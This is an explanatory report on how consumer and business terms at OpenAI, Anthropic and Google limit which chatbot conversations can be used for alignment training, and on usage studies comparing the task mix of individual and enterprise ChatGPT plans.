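# Free, paid and enterprise use in the chatbot conversations left for alignment training

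## Which chatbot conversations may be used for training

Companies that make chatbots train the underlying models in stages. A model first learns to predict text from web pages and other large collections. In later stages, called alignment training, the company shapes how the model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, expresses uncertainty, or refuses a dangerous request. Some of the material for alignment training can come from people's conversations with products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Deployment-derived alignment data means the prompts, replies and user feedback from real use that a company uses to train or test a model's behaviour.

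The terms that customers agree to limit which conversations a chatbot company may use for training. Personal and business accounts have different terms, and under the business terms the company usually keeps conversations out of training unless the customer agrees to share them. Firms presumably use chatbots for different work than people do at home, so the conversations left for training might include too little professional coding, legal and medical work. They might also include too few agent sessions, in which the model carries out many steps with tools, such as editing files or running code, with little human input between steps.

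### How a conversation becomes alignment data

Sometimes a company needs only the prompt from a conversation. If a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, for example, a reviewer can write the answer the model should have given, and the company trains the model to produce answers like it. This method is called supervised fine-tuning. Google uses a similar process for its chatbot Gemini. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models.

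Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to write the answer. The model generates several replies to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or, for code, a program that checks whether the tests pass. In both methods, users supply the prompts, which determine the subjects and situations the model practises on, but the standard for a good reply comes from the reviewer or grader.

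A rating records the user's own judgement of a reply. Where people compare two replies to one prompt, developers commonly train a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a score r. They fit it so that the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The reward model can then grade replies in reinforcement learning. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence than a comparison because the user saw only one reply, but a developer can still train a model to predict which replies users will approve of. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years when a user rates a reply, and may train on that feedback.

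Conversations also help train classifiers, separate models that sort text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic may use chats that its systems flag for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the rules on misuse. It also needs harmless chats, because one of its aims is to reduce false alarms.

Finally, the company can use a conversation as a test case. It holds the conversation back from training, runs each new model on the prompt and scores the response. *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, OpenAI's help page for developers who choose to share their data, lists both testing and training as purposes.

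### Consumer terms and commercial terms

Whether a conversation may be used for training depends mainly on whether the account is under consumer or commercial terms, and little on whether the user pays. An individual plan is an account under consumer terms, either free (ChatGPT Free, Claude Free) or paid (ChatGPT Plus and Pro, Claude Pro and Max). A business plan is an account under commercial terms, such as ChatGPT Business and Enterprise or Claude Team and Enterprise. Commercial terms also cover most API traffic, the requests that software sends to a model without going through the company's own chat app.

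In August 2025, Anthropic changed which conversations it may use for training. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) treats free and paid consumer accounts alike. The company may train on chats from Claude Free, Pro and Max where the user's setting allows it, and on sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from the same accounts. The change did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, including access through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

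Under Anthropic's *Data usage*, part of the Claude Code documentation, the type of account determines whether Anthropic may train on a coding session. A programmer who logs in with a personal Pro account and leaves the training setting on permits Anthropic to train on the session, but if the same programmer opens the same files through an employer's Enterprise account, Anthropic does not train on the session by default. Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, also falls under consumer or commercial terms depending on the account.

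Anthropic presents training on consumer chats as a choice. New users select a setting when they sign up, and existing users had to make a selection after 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since Anthropic had previously trained on such chats only if users had switched the setting on. That description seems right for the consumer terms, which permit training "unless you opt out" in the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a document-monitoring service. Anthropic's description seems right for the sign-up screen. Anthropic's notices do not give the number of accounts with the setting on, which would matter more than either description.

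The change applied only to new or resumed chats. Accepting the new terms did not make a conversation from spring 2025 available for training unless the user reopened it. A usage study that draws on older data may therefore include conversations that the change did not make available for training.

Anthropic still treats consumer and business conversations differently. The changes listed in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, apply only to consumer accounts. They add detail on multi-step tasks and connected apps, and users still control whether Anthropic trains on their conversations. For business customers, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide that it "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". Customer Content includes what the customer's own users type, so if a shop builds an assistant on Claude, Anthropic may not train on the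 shoppers' questions. The contract also classes this content as confidential and limits its use to what the contract requires or permits, which seems to rule out turning it into test cases for future models.

OpenAI also treats personal and business accounts differently. Data sharing is on by default for ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, and users who object have to turn it off. Turning it off keeps only new conversations out of training. For organisations and developers the default is the opposite. OpenAI leaves API traffic out of training, and it does the same with conversations in the workspaces that companies, universities and healthcare providers set up for their staff or students.

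Google may train on chats from personal accounts while a setting called Keep Activity is on, and the notice includes no exception for subscribers to its paid AI plans. Some agent features work only with the setting on, including Gemini Spark, which can operate a remote browser and computer for the user. For organisations that use Gemini through Google Workspace, its suite of office software, Google commits not to train generative models on prompts or responses without the customer's permission.

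| Access | ChatGPT / OpenAI | Claude / Anthropic | Gemini / Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual plan, free or paid | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user's training setting is on | Yes, while Keep Activity is on |
| Business plan | No | No | No |
| Paid API | No | No | No |
| Unpaid API quota | No separate rule | No separate rule | Yes, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK |

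### Where the exceptions lie

The bottom row of the table is the only one where payment determines whether conversations may be used for training. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, in force since 23 March 2026, Google uses prompts and responses from unpaid developer access to improve its products and machine learning technologies, and human reviewers may read and annotate them. Once a developer works through a project with an active billing account, Google stops using the content for such improvements. The terms reserve the API for professional or business purposes, so the unpaid tier supplies some professional traffic that Google may train on. That traffic may include little finished commercial work, because Google tells developers not to submit confidential information through the unpaid tier, and a firm with a product to run would probably soon be paying.

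Feedback is a wider exception. For individual Claude plans, the consumer terms that ConductAtlas reproduces reserve Anthropic's right to train on material that a user has submitted as feedback, or that its systems have flagged for safety review, even after the user opts out. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?*, in its version for commercial products, also allows the company to train on whatever a business user explicitly reports, for instance with the thumbs buttons. The Commercial Terms cover feedback in a separate clause from Customer Content, which is presumably how Anthropic reconciles this with the flat prohibition on training.

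Giving feedback does not always make a conversation available for training. Anthropic sometimes asks Claude Code users how a session is going and then whether it may look at the transcript. If the user agrees, Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months but cannot train models on it. Google's rules vary by product. When personal Gemini users who have switched Keep Activity off send feedback, they also send up to 24 hours of chats, which Google may use to develop its models. Google does not use feedback from Workspace users to train the models behind the Workspace features.

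Businesses can also volunteer data for training through Anthropic's Development Partner Program. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* limits the program to Claude Code inputs and outputs that pass through the first-party API, meaning requests sent directly to Anthropic and not through a cloud reseller. Conversations in Claude's business apps are excluded, as are API calls unrelated to Claude Code. Anthropic stores the shared sessions for up to two years. The contract terms that customers accept when they join are broader. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lets the company train on the data these customers submit to the services, with no mention of Claude Code. If Anthropic keeps to the narrower description on its help page, the program can add business coding sessions to the training data and practically nothing else. A law firm, for example, would have no equivalent way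 to contribute its contract reviews.

OpenAI's sharing scheme for developers covers more kinds of work. An organisation can share feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, or its ordinary API inputs and outputs. In return, some organisations get free use of up to a million tokens a day on the larger models and ten million on the smaller ones, with lower limits for customers in the lower usage tiers. (A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one.) OpenAI does not offer input and output sharing to Enterprise customers, and the free allowance does not cover tool use, so a developer who runs agents has less reason to join. Neither company's help page gives the number of participants or the amount of data they share.

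### The trainable pool

The trainable pool is the set of conversations that a company may still train on after excluding those ruled out by business contracts, opt-outs, deletions and age limits. It is smaller than the set of all individual conversations, and its task mix, the share of use that goes to each kind of task, may differ. Doctors and lawyers who use personal accounts for work have more reason than most people to opt out of training. If many do, the pool contains less medical and legal work than a survey of individual accounts would suggest. This is a guess, and testing it would require opt-out rates for each kind of task.

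Users can keep individual conversations out of training. Claude's incognito chats and ChatGPT's temporary chats are not used for training, whatever the account's setting. The effect of deleting a conversation varies by company. Anthropic will not use a deleted conversation in future training. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, except those it has already separated from the account or must keep for security or legal reasons. Google keeps chats that reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

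The conversations that remain can also be incomplete. When a user connects Claude to a source such as Google Drive, Anthropic leaves the raw content of that source out of its training data, though it may include any passage that the user copies into the chat. The training data may therefore include a discussion of a contract but not the contract itself. This could matter a good deal for professional work, where the difficult material is often in the documents, and a count of conversations by topic would not show that the documents are missing.

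Permission to train on conversations does not show how many a company uses. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, confirms that the company trains ChatGPT on conversations from users who have not opted out, but gives no volumes. Google's reviewers see "a subset" of conversations. The consumer version of Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists permitted chats alongside web text, licensed datasets and material from users or paid crowd workers, without saying how much each contributes. Anthropic also filters or obscures sensitive details before use, which may remove more from a medical conversation than from a request for a recipe. Companies can also choose which permitted conversations to use. If a company used one in a hundred and picked mostly coding, its training set could look very different from the pool of permitted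 conversations. That pool limits what real use can supply under the default rules, but its contents do not show what any company actually trains on.

### Messages, conversations and output tokens

Usage studies report the mix of tasks in different units. Some count messages, usually the prompts that users send. Others count conversations, so a thread of thirty messages counts the same as a single question. A third group counts output tokens, the pieces of text a model generates, which comes closer to measuring how much work the model did.

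The choice of counting unit can change the result greatly. In an invented set of 100 conversations, 95 are requests for advice in which the user sends four messages and gets 300 tokens back each time. The other five are agent sessions with ten user messages each, and every message produces 5,000 tokens of output. Agent work then makes up 5% of conversations, 12% of messages (50 of 430) and 69% of output tokens (250,000 of 364,000). Converting the share of conversations into the share of output tokens requires multiplying it by the average output of an agent session and dividing by the average output of all conversations (5% × 50,000 / 3,640). A study that reports 12% of messages can therefore describe the same use as one that reports 69% of output tokens.

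API requests from software have no natural equivalent in a chat. Programs often resend the earlier steps with each new request, so a forty-step agent job may count as forty requests or as one session. A request can also contain far more input than output. OpenAI explains its free allowance with a hypothetical billing example of a developer who sends eight requests in a day, each of 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. Those token counts include both input and output, and most of a 150,000-token request could be files for the model to read.

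The best unit for measuring training data depends on how the company uses the conversations. If it draws prompts at random from a list of conversations, a long agent session is as likely to be selected as a one-line question, so the share of conversations is the right measure. If it splits sessions into steps and trains on each step, long sessions contribute far more, and the share of tokens or steps would be a closer measure.

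## Three views on what the exclusion of business traffic removes

Business contracts keep a large number of conversations out of the trainable pool, but the contracts don't show what kind of work those conversations contain. The excluded conversations may contain most professional work (the loss view), or plenty of that work may remain in the pool through individual plans (the retention view). A third possibility is that the pool does lose this work, but AI companies can make up for it in other ways (the replacement view).

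These views are mostly inferences from contract terms and usage data. People who write about training on user conversations tend to worry about other issues, such as privacy. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from six American developers and found much the same split between consumer and business data. They call this a "two-tiered system" and object that businesses get privacy the public does not, but they don't discuss any skew in the tasks that models learn from. The people and companies named below each hold one or two premises of a view, but none has set out a whole one.

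### The loss view

The argument runs as follows.

1. Firms put their serious work on business plans and the API, because it involves client secrets, unreleased code or patient records and they want a contract that bars training.
2. Coding and agent sessions move with it, since an agent is most useful when it can reach the firm's own files and systems.
3. The conversations left in the trainable pool therefore lean towards personal and simpler requests.
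4. A model behaves best in situations like those it practised on.

The conclusion is that models get too little practice at professional work, where a bad answer can be expensive.

Some survey evidence supports the claim that work use is concentrated under business contracts. According to *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), a survey of about 2,000 American adults by the research organisation Epoch AI, 38% of employed people on free plans use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 76% of those whose employers pay. Epoch AI leaves open whether employers' subscriptions cause the extra work use or whether heavy users ask for subscriptions. This hardly matters for the loss view, because the work ends up on the employer's plan either way. The survey did not cover which tasks people do, but OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which covers only consumer plans,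 describes coding as a niche activity on them.

Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, come closest to defending the loss view in print. They argue that information from business customers would make models more capable, and they single out software, law and finance. A programmer who asks a model for help discloses the employer's code, and a lawyer who runs a case through one discloses legal strategy. They fear that AI companies will break or evade their promise not to train on this material and then compete with their own customers. They do not claim that today's models behave worse without it. They also allow that the most important knowledge may be tacit and so impossible to reconstruct from what customers type. If so, the contracts remove less of value than the loss view supposes.

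Results reported by GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, give better support to the claim that training on real use improves a model. GitHub built the first models for its Copilot assistant from public data and hand-crafted code samples. It then added records of how Microsoft employees used Copilot, and it reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several languages, which means that programmers kept more of the suggestions. GitHub's announcement gives no figures. It also compares training with and without real interactions, so it cannot show that professional interactions are more useful than amateur ones.

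### The retention view

Someone who holds the retention view can accept every word of the contracts and still deny that serious work stays under them.

1. Many professionals pay for their own accounts, among them freelancers, doctors in small practices and programmers with a Claude Max plan.
2. Employees also use personal accounts for their employers' work, with or without permission.
3. Most of these people leave training switched on.
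4. A small share of a vast pool is still a large number of conversations, and a company needs enough examples of a task more than it needs a representative proportion.

So the trainable pool contains all the professional work that alignment training needs.

The Epoch AI survey also found that 58% of employed people who pay for their own subscription use AI at least as much for work as for anything else. *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a study by MIT's Project NANDA in which employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. These percentages are shares of companies, not of work, so a firm where three people draft emails on their own accounts counts as much as one where the whole engineering team writes code on them.

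Security companies have tried to measure how much AI use at work goes through personal accounts. LayerX estimated that 47% of workplace AI conversations took place under personal identities, as PPC Land reported, and Netskope estimated that 47% of employees who use generative AI do so through personal accounts, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). The matching percentages are a coincidence, because one is a share of conversations and the other is a share of employees. Both companies sell protection against unsupervised AI use, which gives them an incentive to report high rates of it.

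Lagonsin (2026), in *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds*, reports Harmonic Security's conclusion that employees do the same kinds of tasks on whichever AI tool is open. If that is also true across personal and company accounts, which is a further assumption, personal accounts would contain a fair sample of office work. Harmonic also found that 45.6% of personal AI activity took place on plans that employers pay for. Some of what the contracts exclude is therefore presumably personal use, such as holiday planning, and losing it matters little.

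The NANDA study also contains the best reason for doubt. Lichtenberg reports that 70% of users preferred AI for drafting emails, but 90% preferred people for "mission-critical work". Personal accounts could therefore contain a lot of work but little difficult work. However, those answers date from 2025, and agents have changed a lot since then.

It is reasonable to guess that most people leave training on. King and colleagues argue that most users will not opt out unless a company prompts them clearly or makes opting out easy. Anthropic did prompt its existing users, so their argument probably applies more to ChatGPT than to Claude.

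The companies' explanations suggest that they expect data from individual plans to improve their models. Anthropic told consumers that their data would help future models improve at "coding, analysis, and reasoning", and would make its detection of harmful content more accurate. In April 2026, GitHub began to train on data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts unless users opt out, but not from Business and Enterprise accounts. It expects the data to teach its models about development workflows. These statements should be given less weight because they are also meant to persuade people whose consent the companies want. Not all the gains that companies describe are professional. King and colleagues quote Microsoft as saying that more diverse conversations help its models with regional languages, geography, cultural references and trending topics. A model could learn all of this from people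 chatting at home.

On scale the retention view is on firm ground. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*, from a non-profit that develops privacy technology, calls the scale of the data from consumer interactions "significant", and with hundreds of millions of people on ChatGPT every week it would be hard to disagree. But a large count is compatible with everything in the loss view. Suppose that people hold a billion conversations with a chatbot, 700 million on individual plans and 300 million on business plans, and that coding makes up 10% of the individual ones and 40% of the business ones. (These numbers are invented.) Coding is then 19% of all use and 10% of what remains after the exclusion. In general, the exclusion lowers a task's share by

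b × (p_B − p_I),

where b is the business share of all conversations, and p_B and p_I are the task's shares of business and individual conversations. Here that is 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.1), or nine percentage points. Yet 70 million coding conversations remain, before opt-outs. A company that draws conversations at random gets the lower share. A company that goes looking for coding conversations will not run short.

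The pool could have too few examples of rarer tasks. A task that turns up once in ten million individual conversations would appear 70 times, and those 70 might all come from a handful of people.

### The replacement view

The replacement view grants the loss view most of its facts and disputes their importance.

1. A company can find out what the missing work looks like without training on it.
2. Where some examples survive in the pool, it can reweight them, counting them more heavily until the task mix is right.
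3. Where none survive, it can buy, commission or simulate them.
4. A model trained on these substitutes behaves as well as one trained on the real conversations.

On this view the exclusion costs companies money and trouble, and users notice nothing.

Dinneen and Vagle unintentionally support the claim about measurement. They warn business customers that Anthropic has published a method for sorting customers' inputs, with identifying details removed, into clusters by type of use. A company can use such clusters to decide what to order from a data supplier. Dinneen and Vagle also think the contracts are vague about whether a company may use customer information to build test sets or train separate classifiers. Anthropic's confidentiality clause makes that reading doubtful for its own contracts, but the replacement view doesn't depend on that reading.

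The strongest support comes from how companies already get their data. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models. Much of the other paid human work now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. When a chatbot asks users which of two answers they prefer, the company may train on the choice or only use it to compare models, depending, according to Lambert, on the application. If companies rely this heavily on paid specialists, the business contracts may withhold data that alignment training never depended on much.

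Bought data also has a technical advantage. Preference data works best when people compare answers from the current family of models. A supplier can collect those comparisons on demand, while last year's customer chats contain answers from older models. But bought data is expensive and unreliable. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, says that buyers must book coding work weeks ahead, and thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of data never reaches a final model. He describes where the data comes from but does not argue that it fully makes up for the missing business traffic, so the full replacement view is again an inference.

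Some companies try to collect data that is closer to real work. OpenAI has asked contractors to upload work from past or current jobs, including code and presentations, along with the request that prompted it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a Wired report. The contractors get a tool for removing private details. Another route is GitHub's use of Microsoft employees. This suits coding very well because an AI company employs plenty of programmers, but it presumably employs few specialists in fields such as oncology.

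A substitute might lack the reaction of someone with a real problem. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes that claim in its title. The paper collects the moments when users rephrase a request, correct the model or ask for clarification, and discards complaints that apply only to one person, such as that of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and mentions afterwards that it should have been vegan. A contractor who rebuilds a task from memory may never find out that the answer fails.

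Simulated users give tidier feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) examined MemoryBench, a log with simulated feedback, and found that 97% of it contained feedback that was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on. However, a model made those judgements, and a comment can meet all these criteria and still miss something a practising lawyer would have spotted.

### Where the views part

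Five questions separate the three views.

1. How far does the task mix on business plans and the API differ from the mix on individual plans? The loss view needs a wide difference, and it needs business traffic to be a sizeable part of the total, since the two multiply. If the mixes turn out alike, the retention view wins and there is nothing to replace. A difference that appears in output tokens but not in conversations would support the loss view mainly for agent sessions.

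2. What do individual accounts retain? Large numbers of demanding jobs, such as repairing software that a business runs on, would favour the retention view, especially if they included long agent sessions. If the work there is mostly short drafting and looking things up, or if the people with demanding work are the ones who opt out, the loss view gains.

3. Do specialised fields fare worse than the average? Lawyers and doctors have duties of confidentiality that most office workers lack. Members of the public also ask a great many legal and medical questions, so a count by topic could look healthy with hardly a practitioner in it. The finding to look for is who is asking. If practitioners turn up in numbers, the retention view survives its hardest case. If it is nearly all patients and tenants, the loss view is right about these fields even if it is wrong about coding.

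4. Can companies fill the gap? Reweighting can make ten examples count as a hundred, but it can do nothing for a task with no examples at all. The replacement view would gain most from a trial in which a model trained on bought or simulated data handled real professional requests as well as one trained on the same amount of real professional traffic. A lasting advantage for the real traffic would favour the loss view. GitHub's experience cuts both ways, because real interactions improved on hand-crafted samples, and GitHub got them from Microsoft's employees without touching a customer's data.

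5. Does any of this change how models behave? The cleanest test would train the same model on two task mixes of equal size and compare the results on professional work, including whether the model admits uncertainty and whether an agent stops to ask before a risky step. There is already evidence that logs differ in what they cover. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* describes one, WildFB, with 22.6% coding and a good deal of editing and question answering, which lines up with tests of following instructions but barely touches the knowledge-heavy reasoning in a test called MMLU-Pro. Coverage is not behaviour, however. If behaviour on professional work got worse as professional examples became scarcer, and substitutes did not restore it, the loss view would be right about the thing that matters most. If it stayed the same, the replacement view's conclusion would stand even if companies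 never replaced anything, and the retention view's quarrel with the loss view would be mostly about bookkeeping.

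## How far do consumer and business ChatGPT conversations differ?

OpenAI publishes usage figures for both its individual and business plans, but the figures use different categories and cover different months. The evidence on individual plans is better, partly because the main study excluded most of the people and conversations that are also excluded from training.

### The sample closest to the trainable pool

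Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro between May 2024 and June 2025 and picked one user message at random from each. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI, which gave them access to the company's records.

Nobody on the team read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then labelled each message, with up to ten earlier messages from the conversation as context. One classifier labelled whether a message was likely to be part of somebody's job. Its instructions gave "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. Another classifier assigned each message to one of 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. They compared the labels with human judgements on WildChat, a public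 collection of chats whose users had agreed to share them.

The study's sample is very close to the trainable pool because of what the researchers excluded. They dropped users who had opted out of training, users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. They also dropped people who used ChatGPT without logging in, because the dataset had no messages from them before March 2025. The trainable pool differs from individual use as a whole through the same kinds of exclusion: opt-outs, deletions and age limits. Because the sample leaves out everyone who opted out, it cannot show whether doctors and lawyers opt out more often than other people. If they do, the study's percentages already reflect their absence.

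The researchers sampled one message per conversation and weighted the results by the number of messages sent each day, which corrects for differences in daily volume but not in conversation length. The reported shares of messages are therefore probably closer to shares of conversations. If conversations about code contain more messages than average, the study understates programming's share of messages.

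### What people do on individual plans

The share of messages about work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. New users explain little of this fall. Chatterji and colleagues grouped people by sign-up date and found that long-standing users had moved towards personal use at much the same pace as everyone else. These users may have kept their work habits and added personal ones, or they may have taken some of their work elsewhere, such as to an employer's account. The first explanation fits the message counts better, at least for individual plans as a whole, because work messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day over the same year, although some work could still have moved.

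Three topics cover nearly 80% of all messages. Practical Guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and brainstorming, stayed at about 29%. By July 2025, Writing had fallen from 36% to 24% and Seeking Information had risen from 14% to 24%. Over the whole period, computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation 3% and data analysis 0.4%.

Those last three categories make up the topic Technical Help, which fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. The researchers suggest that this "may be" because programming has grown quickly through the API, in AI-assisted code editors and in coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, but they don't test this. If they are right, the decline gives some support to the loss view, since API traffic is outside the pool by default. But some coding done outside the chat window could still be in the pool, because programmers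 can also run coding agents on personal accounts.

The mix of topics looks different among work messages. Writing leads with 40%, and HCAMag's *What employees really use AI for at work* gives the study's other figures as 24.1% for practical guidance, 13.5% for seeking information and 10.0% for technical help. About two-thirds of all Writing messages, at work and elsewhere, ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text that the user supplies. Much of the work in the pool is therefore help with emails and documents. A topic label doesn't show how hard a task is, since editing can mean correcting the grammar in a thank-you note or tightening a clause in a merger agreement.

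The researchers matched conversations from a smaller group of about 40,000 users with publicly listed occupations, through an outside vendor that released only group totals. People in computer-related jobs used ChatGPT for work in 57% of their messages. Technical Help made up 37% of those work messages, compared with 16% in engineering and science and about 8% in other jobs. The pool therefore contains working programmers who ask about technical problems, but they are not typical users. Every occupational group in this subsample had a work share of at least 40%, compared with 27% for all individual plans in June 2025, which suggests that people with a public job history use ChatGPT for work more than others do.

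The technical messages that remain may also be more useful for training than their share suggests. The researchers used another classifier to guess from a user's next message whether the previous answer had satisfied them. Technical Help had 2.7 good exchanges for every bad one, while Self-Expression, which covers greetings, role play and talk about relationships, had more than seven. A message that says the code still crashes tells a developer something specific about what the model got wrong. (A satisfied user may also just leave, in which case the classifier has nothing to go on.)

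### Small shares and large counts

Programming's 4.2% share still amounts to roughly 110 million messages a day, because individual plans carried 2,627 million a day in June 2025.

This figure is rough because it applies an average for the whole sampling period to traffic at the end of that period, when Technical Help had shrunk. If programming remained the same proportion of Technical Help (4.2 of 7.6 percentage points), its share of messages by mid-2025 was closer to 2.8%, or about 73 million a day. Long coding threads would raise the true number. The daily totals also include users who had opted out of training, but the sample used for the percentages excludes them, so the number of programming messages in the training pool must be lower.

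Only slightly more than half of Technical Help messages were for work. Technical Help made up about 10% of work messages, and work made up 27% of all messages, so work-related Technical Help was about 2.7% of the total. The rest presumably includes a good deal of homework. Suppose that half of the 73 million daily programming messages were for a job, and that half of those came from people who had opted out of training. The opt-out share is invented and probably too high, but even then about 18 million professional programming messages a day would be left for training.

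Technical Help's share of messages fell from 12% to about 5%, but its count rose because total messages grew 5.8-fold between June 2024 and June 2025. The count grew by a factor of about 5.8 × 5/12, or 2.4, from about 54 million to 131 million messages a day. Work-related Technical Help grew more slowly, from about 38 million to 72 million. (These estimates combine shares from July with totals from June.) If technical work was moving away from individual plans during that year, new technical use more than made up for it.

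This is good evidence for the retention view on ordinary coding questions. It is weaker evidence for rare tasks, and no evidence for long agent sessions, because a sample with one message per conversation barely captures them.

### Individual plans after June 2025

OpenAI turned the study into a regular series, OpenAI Signals, in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained in the launch report that the series excludes people who declared an age under 18 or opted out of training, so its sample is also close to the pool.

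Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) described the first release, which drew on 100,000 conversations, as showing a steady decline in work-related messages from July 2024 to December 2025, or "fewer work tasks". The share of work messages fell, but their number more than tripled in the first year of that period. Axios also notes that people who used personal accounts for work often persuaded their employers to buy enterprise accounts. When this happens, some of the keenest users' work presumably moves out of the trainable pool.

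The decline may not have continued through 2026. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) describes professional use as growing since the company launched ChatGPT Work, a product for handing over longer tasks. It gives no updated work share, so this is weak evidence of a reversal, but the 27% figure may no longer hold. Other usage patterns had changed little by the second quarter of 2026. Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking still led, and creating or analysing images and other media accounted for 7.8% of messages, compared with just over 7% in mid-2025. People were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task.

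OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026 and adds Go, a cheaper paid plan. OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use because they exclude enterprise accounts and Codex. Leaving out enterprise accounts doesn't matter for a description of the pool, but leaving out Codex sessions might if they came from individual accounts.

Users also try more kinds of tasks over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people on individual plans sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. This fits the earlier finding that existing users changed their habits. Rare tasks may also become better represented as more people try them, though OpenAI does not report which tasks people add.

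### What employees do on business plans

The main study of business use, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan that large organisations buy and manage centrally. It classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, taken from six months after each organisation adopted the plan. The classifier was available only from 30 October 2025 and the data end in March 2026, so the messages are several months newer than those in the 2025 consumer study. All five researchers had ties to OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors, and the study is still a working paper.

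The researchers measured each task by its reach, the share of active users who did it at least once in a week, and by its message volume, the share of all messages spent on it. An accountant who asks one tax question a week adds as much to the reach of tax work as a colleague who asks fifty, but adds only one message to its volume.

In a given week, more than half of active users used ChatGPT to write documentation or other technical text, and nearly half used it for what the paper calls technical digital work. Large shares also used it for research, planning, data analysis, sales and marketing, legal questions and tax. Message volume was more concentrated, with documentation, technical digital work and message drafting producing large shares of the total. Many people used ChatGPT for market research, legal work and tax, but these uses produced comparatively few messages. The remaining messages,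 also a large share, fell into smaller categories.

The difference between reach and volume matters more for training than it would in an ordinary market survey. Volume indicates how many examples the contracts remove, while reach indicates how many different people those examples would have come from. A hundred tax questions from a hundred accountants are likely to be more varied than a hundred from one, so a raw message count would miss some of the variety in the excluded traffic.

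"Technical digital work" here means how-to guidance, not programming. In the paper's appendix, technical and digital help falls under that kind of guidance and presumably covers questions such as how to configure software. Coding has a separate heading with four tasks: planning and creating code, fixing it, extending it and explaining it. A ranking of single tasks therefore makes coding look smaller than it is, because coding is divided into four tasks while documentation is counted as one.

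Most people with a ChatGPT Enterprise account are not programmers. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly active users, and executives, founders and partners 9%. By seniority, managers and directors made up about 24% of users. Early-career staff made up only about 7%, but they sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. The conversations covered by enterprise contracts therefore lean a little towards junior staff, whereas the loss view tends to assume that the missing conversations come from senior specialists.

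Some people on these accounts are students rather than employees. In OpenAI's records of job titles, "student" is the most common title among people without management duties, at 6.7%, more than double the share of "software engineer". Universities can evidently hold Enterprise accounts, so the conversations that the contracts exclude from training must include some coursework.

The organisations are not typical either. Among American public companies, ChatGPT Enterprise adopters had a median of 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for non-adopters. Smaller firms may use AI for different purposes. TechInformed reports a US Census Bureau survey in which 52% of firms that used AI in at least one business function used it in sales and marketing, and 41% in IT. The survey counted firms, not messages, so it doesn't show how much of their AI use went to each purpose.

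OpenAI's *B2B Signals* (May 2026) breaks business use down by department. Writing and communication are the most common uses overall. Almost half of the messages from software development and from data science and engineering concern coding. In IT and security, 60% of messages are requests for how-to guidance, and in finance a tenth involve analysis and calculation. OpenAI chose these departments to show how use follows each team's core duties, so they are likely to be the most striking cases. The report also lists common uses of the API, such as assistants inside other companies' apps, coding tools and customer support, but doesn't give their shares.

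Firms that use AI heavily account for much of the business coding. OpenAI finds that firms in the top 5% for AI use send four times as many coding messages per worker as typical firms. They also generate 3.5 times as many output tokens per worker. Only 36% of that gap comes from sending more messages. The rest comes from longer or more complex output, which message shares don't measure.

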